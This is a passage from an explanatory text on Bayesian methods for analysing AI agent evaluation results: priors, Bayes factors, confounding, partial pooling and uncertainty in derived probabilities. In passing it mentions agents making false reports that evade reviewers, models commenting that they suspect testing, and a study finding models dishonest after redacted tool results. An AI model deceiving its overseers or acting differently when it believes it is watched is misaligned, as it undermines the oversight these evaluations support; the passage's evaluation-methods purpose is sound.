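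Patricia Altham found a Bayesian explanation for this caution in 1969. As Howard (1998) reports in *The 2 × 2 Table*, she showed that the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test exactly equals the posterior probability that the true difference is in the opposite direction to the observed one, under a particular pair of extreme priors. An evaluator who uses Fisher's test to avoid priors therefore gets the same answer as a Bayesian who uses that pair. For the fictional data, the priors are Beta(0, 1) for the tool-error row and Beta(1, 0) for the other row. They add one imagined success after a tool error and one imagined failure without one, which weakens the association seen in the data. The posteriors are Beta(12, 189) and Beta(5, 196), and the probability that tool errors go with a lower failure rate is 3.5%, compared with 2.2% under uniform priors.

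Howard nevertheless thinks that independent uniform priors often produce too much certainty. If an evaluator using them learned that the agent fails in exactly 2% of runs without a tool error, they would be 98% sure that the rate after a tool error is higher, before seeing a single such run. Howard instead proposes a prior under which the log odds of failure in one row follow a normal distribution centred on the log odds in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

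The choice of prior makes a big difference in tiny samples. If one group has 0 successes in 3 trials and the other has 3 in 3, the probability that the true difference is in the opposite direction to the observed one is 1.4% under uniform priors and 9.5% under Howard's. The effect is modest in larger samples. For 2 in 172 against 9 in 171, which is close to the fictional data, the probability rises from 1.7% under uniform priors to 2.9% under Howard's.

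### Testing whether the rates differ at all

The calculations so far estimate which of the two rates is higher and by how much, on the assumption that they differ at least slightly. An evaluator may instead want to know whether the failure rate depends on the condition at all. The usual Bayesian tool for this is the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

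Take first the hypothesis that the rates differ, with independent uniform priors. Every number of failures from 0 to 200 is then equally likely in each row, so the probability of exactly 12 and 4 is 1/201². Under the hypothesis of one common rate, also with a uniform prior, the probability is

C(200, 12) × C(200, 4) / (401 × C(400, 16))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the Bayes factor:

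401 × C(400, 16) / (201² × C(200, 12) × C(200, 4)) ≈ 0.38

The data are therefore about 2.6 times as probable under a common rate as under different rates, which is weak evidence that tool errors make no difference. If the evaluator had thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, they would now give a 72% probability to a common rate, 27% to a higher rate after tool errors and less than 1% to a lower one.

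The same data and priors can give a probability of 0.978 that tool errors go with more failures and a Bayes factor that favours no difference, because the 0.978 assumes that the rates differ and the Bayes factor tests that assumption. A hypothesis fares worse in this test if it spreads its predictions over results that didn't happen. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026) note in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* that two independent uniform priors imply a triangular prior on the difference, which stretches from −100 to +100 points. Under this prior, the average gap is 33 points, and the probability of a gap of more than 10 points is 81%. The observed gap is only 4 points, so a common rate predicts the data better.

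A narrower prior can reverse the verdict. Suppose the evaluator had known in advance that this agent rarely fails, and had used uniform priors that stop at 20% or 10% under both hypotheses:

| Range of the uniform priors | Average gap expected if the rates differ | Bayes factor for different rates | Probability that tool errors go with more failures, if the rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 33 points | 0.38 | 0.98 |
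| 0% to 20% | 6.7 points | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 0% to 10% | 3.3 points | 3.7 | 0.98 |

The Bayes factor changes almost tenfold while the probability of the direction stays the same. But narrowing the prior doesn't raise the Bayes factor indefinitely. If the prior allowed only differences of a tenth of a point, both hypotheses would predict nearly the same data and the Bayes factor would be close to 1. The evaluator also has to choose the range before seeing the results, because fitting it to the results would exaggerate the evidence for a difference.

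This problem has led to opposite conclusions from real data. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) discusses a trial in which 26 of 11,034 people who took a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 who took aspirin. With independent uniform priors on the two rates, the data were about 20 times as probable if aspirin had no effect as if it had one. With normal priors on the average log odds and on the logarithm of the odds ratio, they were about 5 times as probable if aspirin did have an effect. Under the normal priors, the expected gap between the rates is smaller when the rates are low, which is usually sensible, whereas under the uniform priors it is largest when one of the rates is close to 0% or 100%.

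The choice of prior has a large effect on the Bayes factor when neither condition produces a failure, which is common in safety testing. With no failures in 100 runs of each condition, uniform priors give a Bayes factor of about 51 in favour of a common rate. The log-odds prior that Dablander and colleagues recommend for such tests gives 1.4, or almost no evidence either way. It would be a mistake to present the 51 as strong evidence that the condition is harmless. When Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 comparisons from medical trials, the credible intervals for the difference were very similar under both priors, even where the Bayes factors differed greatly.

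Evaluators who report p-values have a related problem, because the same p-value is weaker evidence of an effect in a larger sample. A two-sided p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one in either direction. Aust and colleagues use an approximation that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. For p-values below 0.10 and a standard, fairly broad prior, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is about 3 × p-value × √n, where n is the effective sample size. A p-value of 0.05 with n = 100 gives 1.5, so the data slightly favour no effect. With n = 10,000, the same p-value gives 15.

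Whether to use a Bayes factor depends on whether the two rates could plausibly be exactly equal. Howard thinks they could be when testing a homeopathic remedy against a placebo, but not when comparing infection rates in English and Scottish cattle, because those rates are sure to differ at least slightly. A tool error changes what the agent reads and what it can do next, so it would be surprising if the failure rate stayed exactly the same. In that case, the posterior for the difference is more informative than a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor makes more sense for a condition that ought to be irrelevant, such as a random identification number in the prompt, because an exactly equal rate is more plausible.

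### Conditions the tester assigns and conditions the run reveals

None of these measures shows that the condition causes the failures. Whether we can infer causation depends on how the cases came to have the condition. Howard distinguishes two designs that produce the same table. In a comparative trial, the experimenter takes one group of subjects and randomly assigns each a treatment. In the other design, the experimenter samples from two existing populations. The calculation is the same for both, but only random assignment ensures that any differences between the groups beforehand are due to chance.

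An evaluator can run the equivalent of a comparative trial by randomly choosing which prompts will include a tool error, or by running every prompt with and without one. A higher failure rate after tool errors is then evidence that the errors cause failures, subject to the uncertainty in the posterior. With only 20 prompts in each condition, random allocation can still put the harder prompts in one condition by chance, which is one reason to use the same prompts in both.

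Evaluators can observe many interesting conditions but not control them. For example, an evaluator might record whether the model writes that it suspects it is being tested, and find that the model fails less often when it writes this. The suspicion may make the model more careful. But it may also be that the most artificial prompts provoke the remark and are easy. Or the model may comment on its situation only when the task is going well and it has little else to write about. All three explanations would produce the same table. To distinguish them, the evaluator would have to change something directly, for instance by adding or removing the details that make a prompt look like a test.

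A third variable can even reverse the direction of a dependence, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose another evaluator collects 2,000 runs from an agent's ordinary use, where tool errors happen by themselves and mostly on hard tasks:

| Tasks | Failures with a tool error | Failures without a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Hard | 90 of 900 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
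| All | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

Over all tasks, failures are three times as common after a tool error, but they are slightly less common when easy and hard tasks are considered separately. The overall difference arises mainly because tool errors are more common on hard tasks, which fail more often. If both columns had half easy and half hard tasks, the failure rates would be 5.5% with a tool error and 7.0% without.

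Collecting more runs wouldn't separate the effect of tool errors from that of difficulty. The overall difference of 6.1 points mixes the two, and it is already almost six standard deviations from zero, so we can be very confident that it isn't zero. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this mixture more precise.

Comparing runs of equal difficulty solves the problem in this example, but it supports a causal conclusion only if no other unrecorded variable affects both tool errors and failures. The evaluator also must not adjust for consequences of the condition. If tool errors lead the agent to take more steps, and longer runs fail more often, comparing only runs of equal length would hide part of the effect of tool errors on failure.

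### Picking out the largest of many dependencies

Evaluators usually record several conditions, such as the prompt's language, its length, the tools available and the time of day, and may then report whichever has the strongest link to failure. When they choose from many conditions, the link they report is usually weaker than it appears in the data.

If an evaluator tested 20 conditions that have no effect, each on its own 400 runs with an overall failure rate of 4%, chance alone would make the observed differences vary with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The largest of the 20 differences would average about 3.7 points, almost the same as the 4 points for tool errors. The chance that at least one condition had a posterior probability of 0.978 or more of raising the failure rate would be roughly one in three. The fictional result is therefore fairly convincing if the evaluator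 suspected tool errors from the start, but much less so if tool errors were singled out for having the largest difference among 20 candidates.

Ranking conditions by mutual information is also biased toward conditions with more categories, which get higher scores by chance. If a condition has no effect, its observed mutual information in n runs averages roughly (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) in natural units, where r and s are the numbers of condition and outcome categories. With 400 runs and a yes-or-no outcome, this is about 0.002 bits for a condition with two values and 0.016 bits for one with ten. An irrelevant condition with ten values would typically score about twice as high as the tool errors in the fictional data. To account for sampling error, Hutter and Zaffalon used the whole posterior distribution of the mutual information to choose inputs for a classifier. One of their two methods did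 better on real data sets than the usual ranking by observed values.

If the prior is right, a Bayesian estimate for tool errors doesn't need to account for how many other conditions the evaluator looked at, because the posterior depends only on the tool-error data. But a uniform prior for every rate implies that large effects are common. If most of the 20 conditions have very little effect, this prior will lead the evaluator to overestimate whichever effect looks largest. A better prior would be based on how large the effects usually are across all 20 conditions, and would pull the extreme estimates towards the rest. In every scenario of Wolbers and colleagues' clinical trial simulations, such estimates had a lower mean squared error than separate estimates for each group of patients.

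The simplest protection is to test the condition that showed the largest difference in failure rate again on new runs. The evaluator can analyse these runs as a single planned comparison, and if the original difference was due to chance, the expected difference in the new runs is zero. When new runs are too expensive, the evaluator should at least report how many conditions they examined.

Some dependencies are too large for selection to explain. In Sethi and colleagues' study of tool failures, the model was dishonest in 45% of replies where the tool returned a redacted value, compared with 10% across the other seven types of failure. If the questions were independent, that gap would be more than six standard deviations from zero, far more than chance would produce even after picking the largest of eight rates.

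## Tables with many conditions and few runs per row

The fictional table has two rows, with 200 runs in each. But evaluators usually record more than one condition, and each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows. Six conditions make 2⁶ = 64 rows, so 1,000 runs leave about 16 per row. Ten conditions make 1,024 rows, with about one run for each. Bayesian networks have the same problem, because giving a node more parents makes the network more flexible but leaves less data for each probability in the node's table (Petitjean, 2017).

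Many rows will have fewer than 16 runs, because some combinations are much rarer than others. If each of the six conditions holds in 20% of runs, independently of the others, about 262 of the 1,000 runs will have none of them. Of the 64 rows, 42 will average about four runs or fewer, and the row with all six conditions will come up about once in 15,600 runs. In *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of language models across languages, many combinations of language and benchmark had only one trial.

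If the evaluator updates each row separately with a uniform prior, a row with 1 failure in 16 runs has a 95% interval from 1.5% to 28.7%, which is too wide to be much use.

Ranking the rows is even less reliable. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 4% in all 64 rows and each row has 16 independent runs. About 33 rows will have no failures, but there is a 79% chance that at least one row will have three or more (an observed rate of about 19% or higher). The evaluator would calculate a 99.6% probability that the rate in a row with three failures exceeds 4%. Much of that confidence comes from the uniform prior, under which the probability is already 96% before any runs.

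### Estimating the rows together

*Partial pooling* means estimating several rates together, so that rows with little data are drawn towards the rest. It is a compromise between treating every row separately and giving them all the same rate. Azzimonti, Corani and Zaffalon (2017), in *Hierarchical Multinomial-Dirichlet model for the estimation of conditional probability tables*, dropped the usual assumption that rows are independent before any data arrive. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model has three levels:

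1. All rows share a mean failure rate, m, which is unknown and has its own prior.
2. Each row's failure rate comes from a Beta distribution with mean m and equivalent sample size s, which is Beta(sm, s(1 − m)).
3. Each run in a row fails with that row's probability.

With more than two outcomes, Dirichlet distributions replace the Beta distributions. For a row with k failures in n runs, the posterior mean is

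(k + s × m̂) / (n + s)

where m̂ is the posterior mean of m, based on every row in the table. This is the ordinary Beta formula, except that the data from the other rows help set the prior. There is no simple formula for m̂, but Azzimonti and colleagues' approximation takes less than a second per table, compared with a couple of minutes for full simulation.

For a row with 1 failure in 5 runs, the observed rate is 20%. A uniform prior pulls the estimate towards 50%, raising it to 28.6%. If the prior is instead centred on a shared mean of m = 4%, estimated from the whole table, and has the weight of s = 20 runs, the estimate is (1 + 0.8)/(5 + 20), or 7.2%. The row's own data get a weight of 5/25 and the shared mean gets 20/25. If m and s were known exactly, the 95% interval would be 0.8% to 19.9%, compared with 4.3% to 64.1% under the uniform prior.

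The standard deviation of the true rates across rows is √(m(1 − m)/(s + 1)), so the rates hardly differ when s is large. The table below compares two rows with the same observed rate of 20%, assuming a shared mean of 4%.

| s | Standard deviation of true rates | Estimate for 1 of 5 | Estimate for 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3 points | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 4.3 points | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 4.8% | 9.3% |

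A row with no runs gets an estimate of 4% instead of 50%, but the 4% is based entirely on runs from other rows.

With pooling, the rows' posteriors are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same uncertain m. To estimate the difference between two rows, an evaluator should draw a value of m first and then draw both rates using that value.

Azzimonti and colleagues tested the model on simulated tables with two to eight rows and 20 to 640 observations. When they chose the shared mean at random, pooling usually had a lower squared error than separate estimates with a uniform prior. This advantage grew with the number of rows and shrank with more data. When the shared mean was almost exactly uniform, which is ideal for the separate estimates, pooling was only slightly worse. In both tests, the rows' true probabilities varied around a common mean, as the model assumes, so the simulations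 don't show how well it estimates a row that differs greatly from the others.

Pooled tables also predicted new cases better than separately estimated ones on all five real datasets tested, each with its own Bayesian network. The gain was smallest on the dataset whose network had the fewest arrows per node, and therefore the smallest tables. In a further test, the networks classified 1,000 new cases from each dataset. With 20 or 40 training cases, pooling raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points over one standard prior and about 10 over another. The gains mostly faded with more data, although 1 to 2 points remained on two datasets at 1,280 training cases.

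### Replacing the table with a regression

This model treats all rows as equally similar, but two rows that differ in one condition probably have more in common than two that differ in all six. *Dependent Dirichlet Priors and Optimal Linear Estimators for Belief Net Parameters* (2012) uses a prior in which rows with similar conditions have similar probabilities.

A more common way to use the similarity is logistic regression, which replaces the 64 separate rates with a formula:

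log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆

Each x is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The seven parameters are the baseline and the main effect of each condition. A condition multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, e^β, whatever the other conditions are. If the runs are spread evenly, the evaluator can estimate each factor from 500 runs with the condition and 500 without it, instead of relying on the 16 runs in a single row of the table.

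The model needs fewer parameters because it assumes that conditions don't interact. An *interaction* term, such as β₁₂x₁x₂, lets two conditions together have a larger or smaller effect than their separate factors imply. Six conditions have 15 pairs, so adding a term for every pair brings the total to 22 parameters. Adding the interactions among three or more conditions brings it to 64, the same as the full table.

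Leaving out interactions can be dangerous when a rare combination causes most of the harm. Suppose tool errors and tight time limits are fairly harmless alone but not together:

| Conditions | Failures | Observed rate | Regression without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 of 810 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool error only | 2 of 90 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Time limit only | 2 of 90 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Both | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 21.1% |

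The regression roughly halves the estimated failure rate for the dangerous combination and doubles the estimate for each condition alone. An interaction term would bring the estimate for the combination back to 40%, but the evidence for including the term is modest (p-value of about 0.03). That evidence would be weaker still if the evaluator had picked this pair out of all 15 pairs.

If the evaluation had no runs with both conditions, the regression would predict a failure rate of about 5% for the combination, and the data would contain no evidence that the true rate was 40%.

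### Methods for evaluating subgroups

Fairness researchers have the same problem when they measure how well a system works for groups defined by several traits at once. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used hospital records of diabetes patients to evaluate a model that predicts readmission. They divided 5,000 records by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Eight groups had fewer than 10 records, and Hispanic women over 80 had only 6.

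Their regression includes a term for each race, age band and gender, plus a separate term for each of the 32 groups. A penalty shrinks all of these terms towards zero. With no penalty, each group's estimate uses only that group's data, and with a very large penalty, every group gets the same estimate. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting, picks a penalty in between. A group's estimate can therefore depart from the overall pattern if its data justify it.

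The regression was much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups with 25 or fewer records. It also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower while keeping their coverage close to the target. Two simpler pooling methods were about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

They also tested whether interactions were needed to explain the errors of five speech recognition systems. An analysis of 4,282 recordings supported an interaction between race and gender, but the recordings came from only 105 people. Averaging the results for each speaker removed the evidence for an interaction. An evaluator who treats related runs as independent can be misled in the same way.

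*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each group's error rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute, effects for combinations of attributes and a deviation specific to that group. The method estimates from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be. It clearly beat the other methods, including Herlihy and colleagues' regression, on the diabetes records and on a test in which Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes. Most of the benefit came from the overall level and the single-attribute effects, and adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse in one comparison.

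SureMap can also use evaluations of the same system by other organisations. Khodak and colleagues simulated this by treating 50 US states and territories as separate customers of one income classifier. Sharing summary results typically halved the average error compared with separate estimates, and improved accuracy for 48 of the 50. In a speech recognition test with 20 customers, sharing reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

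For language models, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combined each topic's observed accuracy with a prediction from a regression. The weight on the observed accuracy is

A / (A + σ²)

where σ² is the sampling variance of the topic's observed accuracy and A is how much true accuracies vary around the regression's predictions. The data can supply A, because any variation beyond what sampling would produce must be real. On multiple-choice tests of four models, the average squared error was 30% lower than for separate estimates, and the intervals were 20% narrower. Pooling doesn't always help, though. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most topics have plenty of questions, the squared error rose from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

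Pooling has since spread to other kinds of AI evaluation. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to benchmarks whose tasks have very different numbers of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools related subdomains but keeps broader domains independent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices with five biology tasks. It compared separate and pooled statistical models and used cross-validation to select a pooled one.

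The most detailed recent test suggests that what estimates are pooled towards matters more than whether they are pooled. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from a random tenth of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. They checked the estimates against the results for all the questions. Estimating each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pulling the estimates towards a single mean barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each task type belonged to. Interval coverage stayed between 93% and 95%.

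The best model also depends on the data. In a second test, with users' ratings of 21 chatbots in three kinds of conversation, grouping the results by chatbot helped in one version of the model and hurt in another. Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a form of cross-validation that chooses between models using only the sampled results. It corrects for noise in the held-out data, which would otherwise make every model's error look larger than it is. In the sample they describe in detail, it ranked all seven candidate models in the same order as their true errors.

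These methods mostly aim for a low average error across rows. A large error in one rare row has little effect on that average, even if that row matters most for safety.

### When one row really is different

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide a row with an unusually high failure rate. Suppose the agent fails half the time under one combination of conditions, and the evaluator observes 8 failures in 16 runs. With a shared mean of 4% and s = 20, the pooled estimate is 24.4%, and the 95% interval from 12% to 39% excludes the true rate of 50%. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards showing less disparity, which can make a system look fairer than it is.

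Pooling sometimes reverses the direction of an estimated effect. Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed a trial of a cancer drug in which a low-risk group had only 40 cases of progression or death. The estimate from that group alone was a 17% increase in the rate of these events with the drug, while the pooled estimates were reductions of between 11% and 32%. The 95% interval for the separate estimate ran from a 37% reduction to more than a doubling, so that group's data alone couldn't show whether the drug raised or lowered the rate.

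In the simulations, where the true effects are known, pooling identified the exceptional group more often but gave less reliable intervals for its effect. In one scenario, the drug worked overall but had no effect in one of 25 overlapping groups. Pooled estimates correctly ranked this group worst in 63% to 67% of simulated trials, compared with 51% for separate estimates. Pooling probably helps here because it moves the estimates for small groups that look bad by chance closer to the average. But the pooled 95% intervals for the exceptional group contained the true effect in only 73% to 93% of trials, depending on the model, while the separate intervals contained it in 95%, as intended. Every group included at least 15% of the patients, so these results may not apply to a combination of conditions with only a few runs.

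Learning s from the data partly answers the objection. If the rows vary a lot, s will be small and each row will mostly keep its own estimate. This helps less when only one row is unusual, because a single s has to describe every row. If 63 rows have a true failure rate of 4% and one has a rate of 50%, the spread of the true rates corresponds to an s of about 13, and 8 failures in 16 runs gives an estimate of only about 30% for the unusual row. Azzimonti and colleagues avoid most of the problem by fixing s at the number of outcomes. With s = 2 the estimate would be 45%, but the method would also reduce noise less in the other rows.

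A heavier-tailed prior works better because it allows most rows to be similar and a few to be very different. A simple version assumes that 95% of rows come from the Beta distribution with mean 4% and s = 20, and that the other 5% could have any failure rate with equal probability:

| Failures | Observed rate | Pooled, s = 20 | Pooled, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
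| 3 of 16 | 18.8% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| 8 of 16 | 50.0% | 24.4% | 48.2% |

The heavier-tailed prior still shrinks the estimates for rows that could easily be noise, but it leaves the row with 8 failures almost unchanged. Wolbers and colleagues found a smaller benefit from a *horseshoe* prior, which concentrates most effects near zero but lets a few be large. In 65% of trials, the model with this prior identified the group in which the drug didn't work, compared with 62% for the same model with a normal prior. Its intervals also had better coverage.

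Another approach shares information across rows without assuming they are alike. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) combines automated scores with a smaller number of trusted labels. Similarities between tasks make its estimates more precise, but the method remains valid if the tasks differ.

No prior can reveal a dangerous combination that the evaluation never ran. If the evaluator suspects one in advance, it is best to test it deliberately and leave it out of the pooling. For the remaining rows, it makes sense to report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, much as Wolbers and colleagues recommend for clinical trials. It also makes sense to do more runs on any row where the two differ widely. With s = 20 and 200 runs, a row's own data would have a weight of 91% in its pooled estimate.

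## Carrying uncertainty into probabilities computed from several tables

Answering many questions about an agent requires more than one row of a table. An operator may want the overall failure rate in ordinary use, the share of failures that involve a tool error, or the probability of a chain of events, such as a tool error followed by a false report that nobody notices. Each answer combines several uncertain rates, so it is uncertain too.

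Suppose that tool errors occur in 10% of deployed runs, instead of the 50% that the evaluator chose for the fictional test. If t is this share, the overall failure rate in deployment is

r = t × p₁ + (1 − t) × p₀

The posterior means for the two rows are 6.4% and 2.5%, which give an r of 2.9%, whereas 4% of all test runs failed. The test overstates the failure rate because it has too many tool errors.

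Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of test cases can affect measured accuracy. In one example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of about 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy on randomly chosen pets would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real frequencies.

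Reweighting corrects only the mix of rows and assumes that the failure rate within each row is the same in deployment as in the test. If real tool errors mostly happen on tasks harder than the evaluator's prompts, 6.4% is the wrong rate to put into the formula.

### Simulating the answer

The simulation that gave a posterior for the risk ratio works for any number of tables, as long as each repetition draws every uncertain entry and calculates the result from those draws. For the overall failure rate, it gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 5.2%. About 97% of the variance comes from the row for runs without a tool error, because those make up 90% of deployed runs. Additional test runs without a tool error would therefore improve the estimate of the overall rate more than runs with one, even though failures are more common after tool errors.

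The same method works for a chain of events. Suppose that human reviewers missed 15 of 50 false reports in a separate exercise. With a uniform prior, the mean probability of missing one is 31%. The probability that a deployed run has a tool error, produces a false report and gets past the reviewers is 0.1 × 0.064 × 0.31, or about 20 in 10,000. The 95% interval runs from 9 to 35 in 10,000.

### The share of failures that involve a tool error

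In the test data, 12 of the 16 failures (75%) came after a tool error. For deployed runs, Bayes' theorem gives

P(tool error | failure) = t × p₁ / r = 0.1 × 0.064 / 0.029 ≈ 22%

So someone who fixed tool errors because they precede three quarters of failures would probably be disappointed. The simulation gives a 95% interval of 10% to 49%, which reflects only the uncertainty about the two failure rates.

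The central estimate also depends heavily on t. It would be 12% if tool errors occurred in 5% of deployed runs and 39% if they occurred in 20%. An evaluator who isn't sure that t is 10% should give it a distribution as well. A Beta(10, 90) distribution, for example, has a mean of 10% and a 95% interval of 5% to 17%, which is roughly the uncertainty after seeing 10 tool errors in 100 deployed runs. If the simulation also draws t from this distribution, the interval for the share of failures widens to 8–52%.

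The same uncertainty about t barely affects the overall failure rate, whose standard deviation stays at about 1.0 points. The two failure rates are only about 4 points apart, so moving a few percent of runs from one row to the other changes r very little.

### A formula for the variance

Simulation was expensive in large networks when Van Allen and colleagues derived a formula for the variance of any such answer in 2001. They treat the answer as a function of all the table entries and approximate it by a straight line near their posterior means. Statisticians call this the *delta method*. Each row of each table then contributes

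[Σ dᵢ²mᵢ − (Σ dᵢmᵢ)²] / (A + 1)

and the variance of the answer is the sum of these contributions.

- mᵢ is the posterior mean of outcome i in that row.
- dᵢ is the derivative of the answer with respect to that entry, or how fast the answer changes as the entry changes.
- The bracket is the variance of dᵢ across the row's outcomes. It is zero if the row has no effect on the answer.
- A is the number of runs in the row, including the prior's imagined runs, so more data make the contribution smaller.

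The derivatives come from probabilities that the network can already compute. If H is the event in question, E is the evidence and Xᵢ is the event that a run falls in this row with outcome i, then

dᵢ = [P(H and Xᵢ | E) − P(H | E) × P(Xᵢ | E)] / mᵢ

For a yes-or-no outcome, each row's contribution to the answer's variance is the posterior variance of its failure rate times the square of the answer's sensitivity to that rate. In the fictional example, H is a tool error and E is a failure. Raising p₁ by one percentage point raises the answer by about 2.7 points, and raising p₀ by one point lowers it by about 7.0. The two rates have standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.1 points, so they contribute standard deviations of 4.7 and 7.7 points to the answer. The standard deviation of the answer is √(4.7² + 7.7²), or 9.0 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the row without a tool error, which had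 only four failures.

### How well the formula works

Van Allen and colleagues tested whether their intervals contained the right share of the posterior. They generated random tables for a network of four yes-or-no variables, drew between 10 and 40 cases from them and computed the posterior. They calculated intervals for six queries and counted how many of 100 posterior draws fell outside each interval. For 90% intervals, the share outside differed from the expected 10% by an average of 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the query and sample size. Even perfect intervals would have shown an average difference of 2.4 points, because 100 draws give only a rough estimate of the share. The results were similar on Alarm, a much larger network for monitoring hospital patients.

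The approximation got worse as queries became more complicated. Van Allen and colleagues tested it on random networks of ten variables, changing the numbers of query and evidence variables. With one of each, the share of draws outside 60% intervals differed from 40% by an average of 4.2 percentage points, close to the 3.9 expected from perfect intervals. With five of each, the average difference was 16 points. They suggest that the straight-line approximation may be less accurate for complicated queries, or that the probabilities may be too close to zero for a normal distribution to fit well.

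*Quantifying the Uncertainty of a Belief Net Response* (Van Allen, Singh and colleagues, 2007), a longer study, examined these two problems separately. The variance was fairly accurate. Its average error on each of four networks was under 14% with 25 cases and about 7% or less with 200. The normal distribution was a bigger problem, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, where part of the interval can fall below 0 or above 1. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance worked better. With 300 cases, statistical tests rejected the normal distribution for 50 of 100 queries on the Alarm network and the Beta distribution for 16.

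These tests compare the intervals with the posterior, so they don't show how often the intervals contain the true probability. That also depends on the prior and on whether the network is right.

The fictional data are a hard case for the formula because one row has so few failures. The choice of distribution makes a visible difference to the interval for the share of failures that involve a tool error:

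| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 10% to 49% |
| Variance formula with a normal distribution | 5% to 40% |
| Variance formula with a Beta distribution | 8% to 42% |
| Variance formula with a normal distribution for the log odds | 10% to 44% |

All three approximations put the upper end too low. They would still be far better than treating the 22% as an ordinary proportion of all 400 runs, which would give a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. That shortcut performed poorly when Van Allen and colleagues tested it on Alarm.

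*Improved Mean and Variance Approximations for Belief Net Responses via Network Doubling* (Hooper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2012) gives a method that avoids the straight-line approximation. If two runs both fail and depend on the same unknown rates, then for any given rates, the probability that both involved a tool error is the square of the probability that one did. The network can therefore compute the average of the squared probability in the same way as it computes the average probability. Subtracting the square of the average probability gives the variance. The calculation in effect adds two imaginary failures to the data, and a further adjustment corrects most of the resulting error. For the fictional data, the adjusted method gives a standard deviation of 9.9 points, the same as simulation, while the delta method gives 9.0.

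Doubling is most useful in small networks or with little data. It took 282 seconds to answer 100 queries on the Alarm network, while the delta method took 11 seconds. For a table with two rows, an evaluator has little reason to use either method, because simulation now takes a fraction of a second.

### When average entries give the right answer

The 22% comes from putting the mean of each table entry into Bayes' theorem. Calculating the share separately for each simulated pair of rates and then averaging the results gives 24.8%. Both numbers come from the same posterior, and more draws won't eliminate the difference, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

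Which figure is right depends on the question. *Conditional Probability Estimation* (Cattaneo, 2016) shows that mean entries give the correct predictive probability. If the agent fails tomorrow and the evaluator knows nothing else about the run, the probability that the failure involved a tool error is 22.4%. The 24.8% is the posterior mean of the long-run share of failures that involve a tool error, and the interval of 10% to 49% describes the uncertainty about that share.

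The two differ because a failure is evidence about the failure rates. A failure tomorrow is more likely if the overall rate is high, so the evaluator should give more weight to simulated draws with a high overall rate. These draws tend to have a high p₀, since most deployed runs have no tool error, and a high p₀ means tool errors account for a smaller share of failures. Weighting each draw by its overall failure rate lowers the average from 24.8% to exactly the 22.4% computed from the mean entries. Cattaneo points out that this weighting doesn't count the failure twice, and that the same reasoning applies when the failure is only hypothetical.

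The answer computed from mean entries is the posterior mean of the query after adding one more observation of the evidence, here one failure of unknown origin. Hooper and colleagues make this correction to Van Allen and colleagues, who had treated the answer as the posterior mean without that extra observation. The two means usually differ only slightly, and the difference shrinks as data accumulate.

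When each step in a chain of events has its own independent rate, the distinction disappears because the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so 20 in 10,000 is correct on either reading. But using mean entries gives the wrong answer when the same unknown rate applies several times. If the overall failure rate were exactly 2.9%, the probability of no failures in the next 100 deployed runs would be about 5%. Averaged over the posterior, it is about 8%, because the rate may well be lower than 2.9% and a low rate makes 100 runs without a failure much more likely.

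Using observed rates instead of posterior means can cause much larger errors. In one of Cattaneo's examples, a classifier learns from 50 cases in each of two classes and must classify a new case that has two features. One feature almost perfectly identifies class A. The other is nearly uninformative, but it happened to appear in one class B case and no class A cases. The observed rates therefore give class A a probability of zero, while a uniform prior for each table entry gives it 93%.

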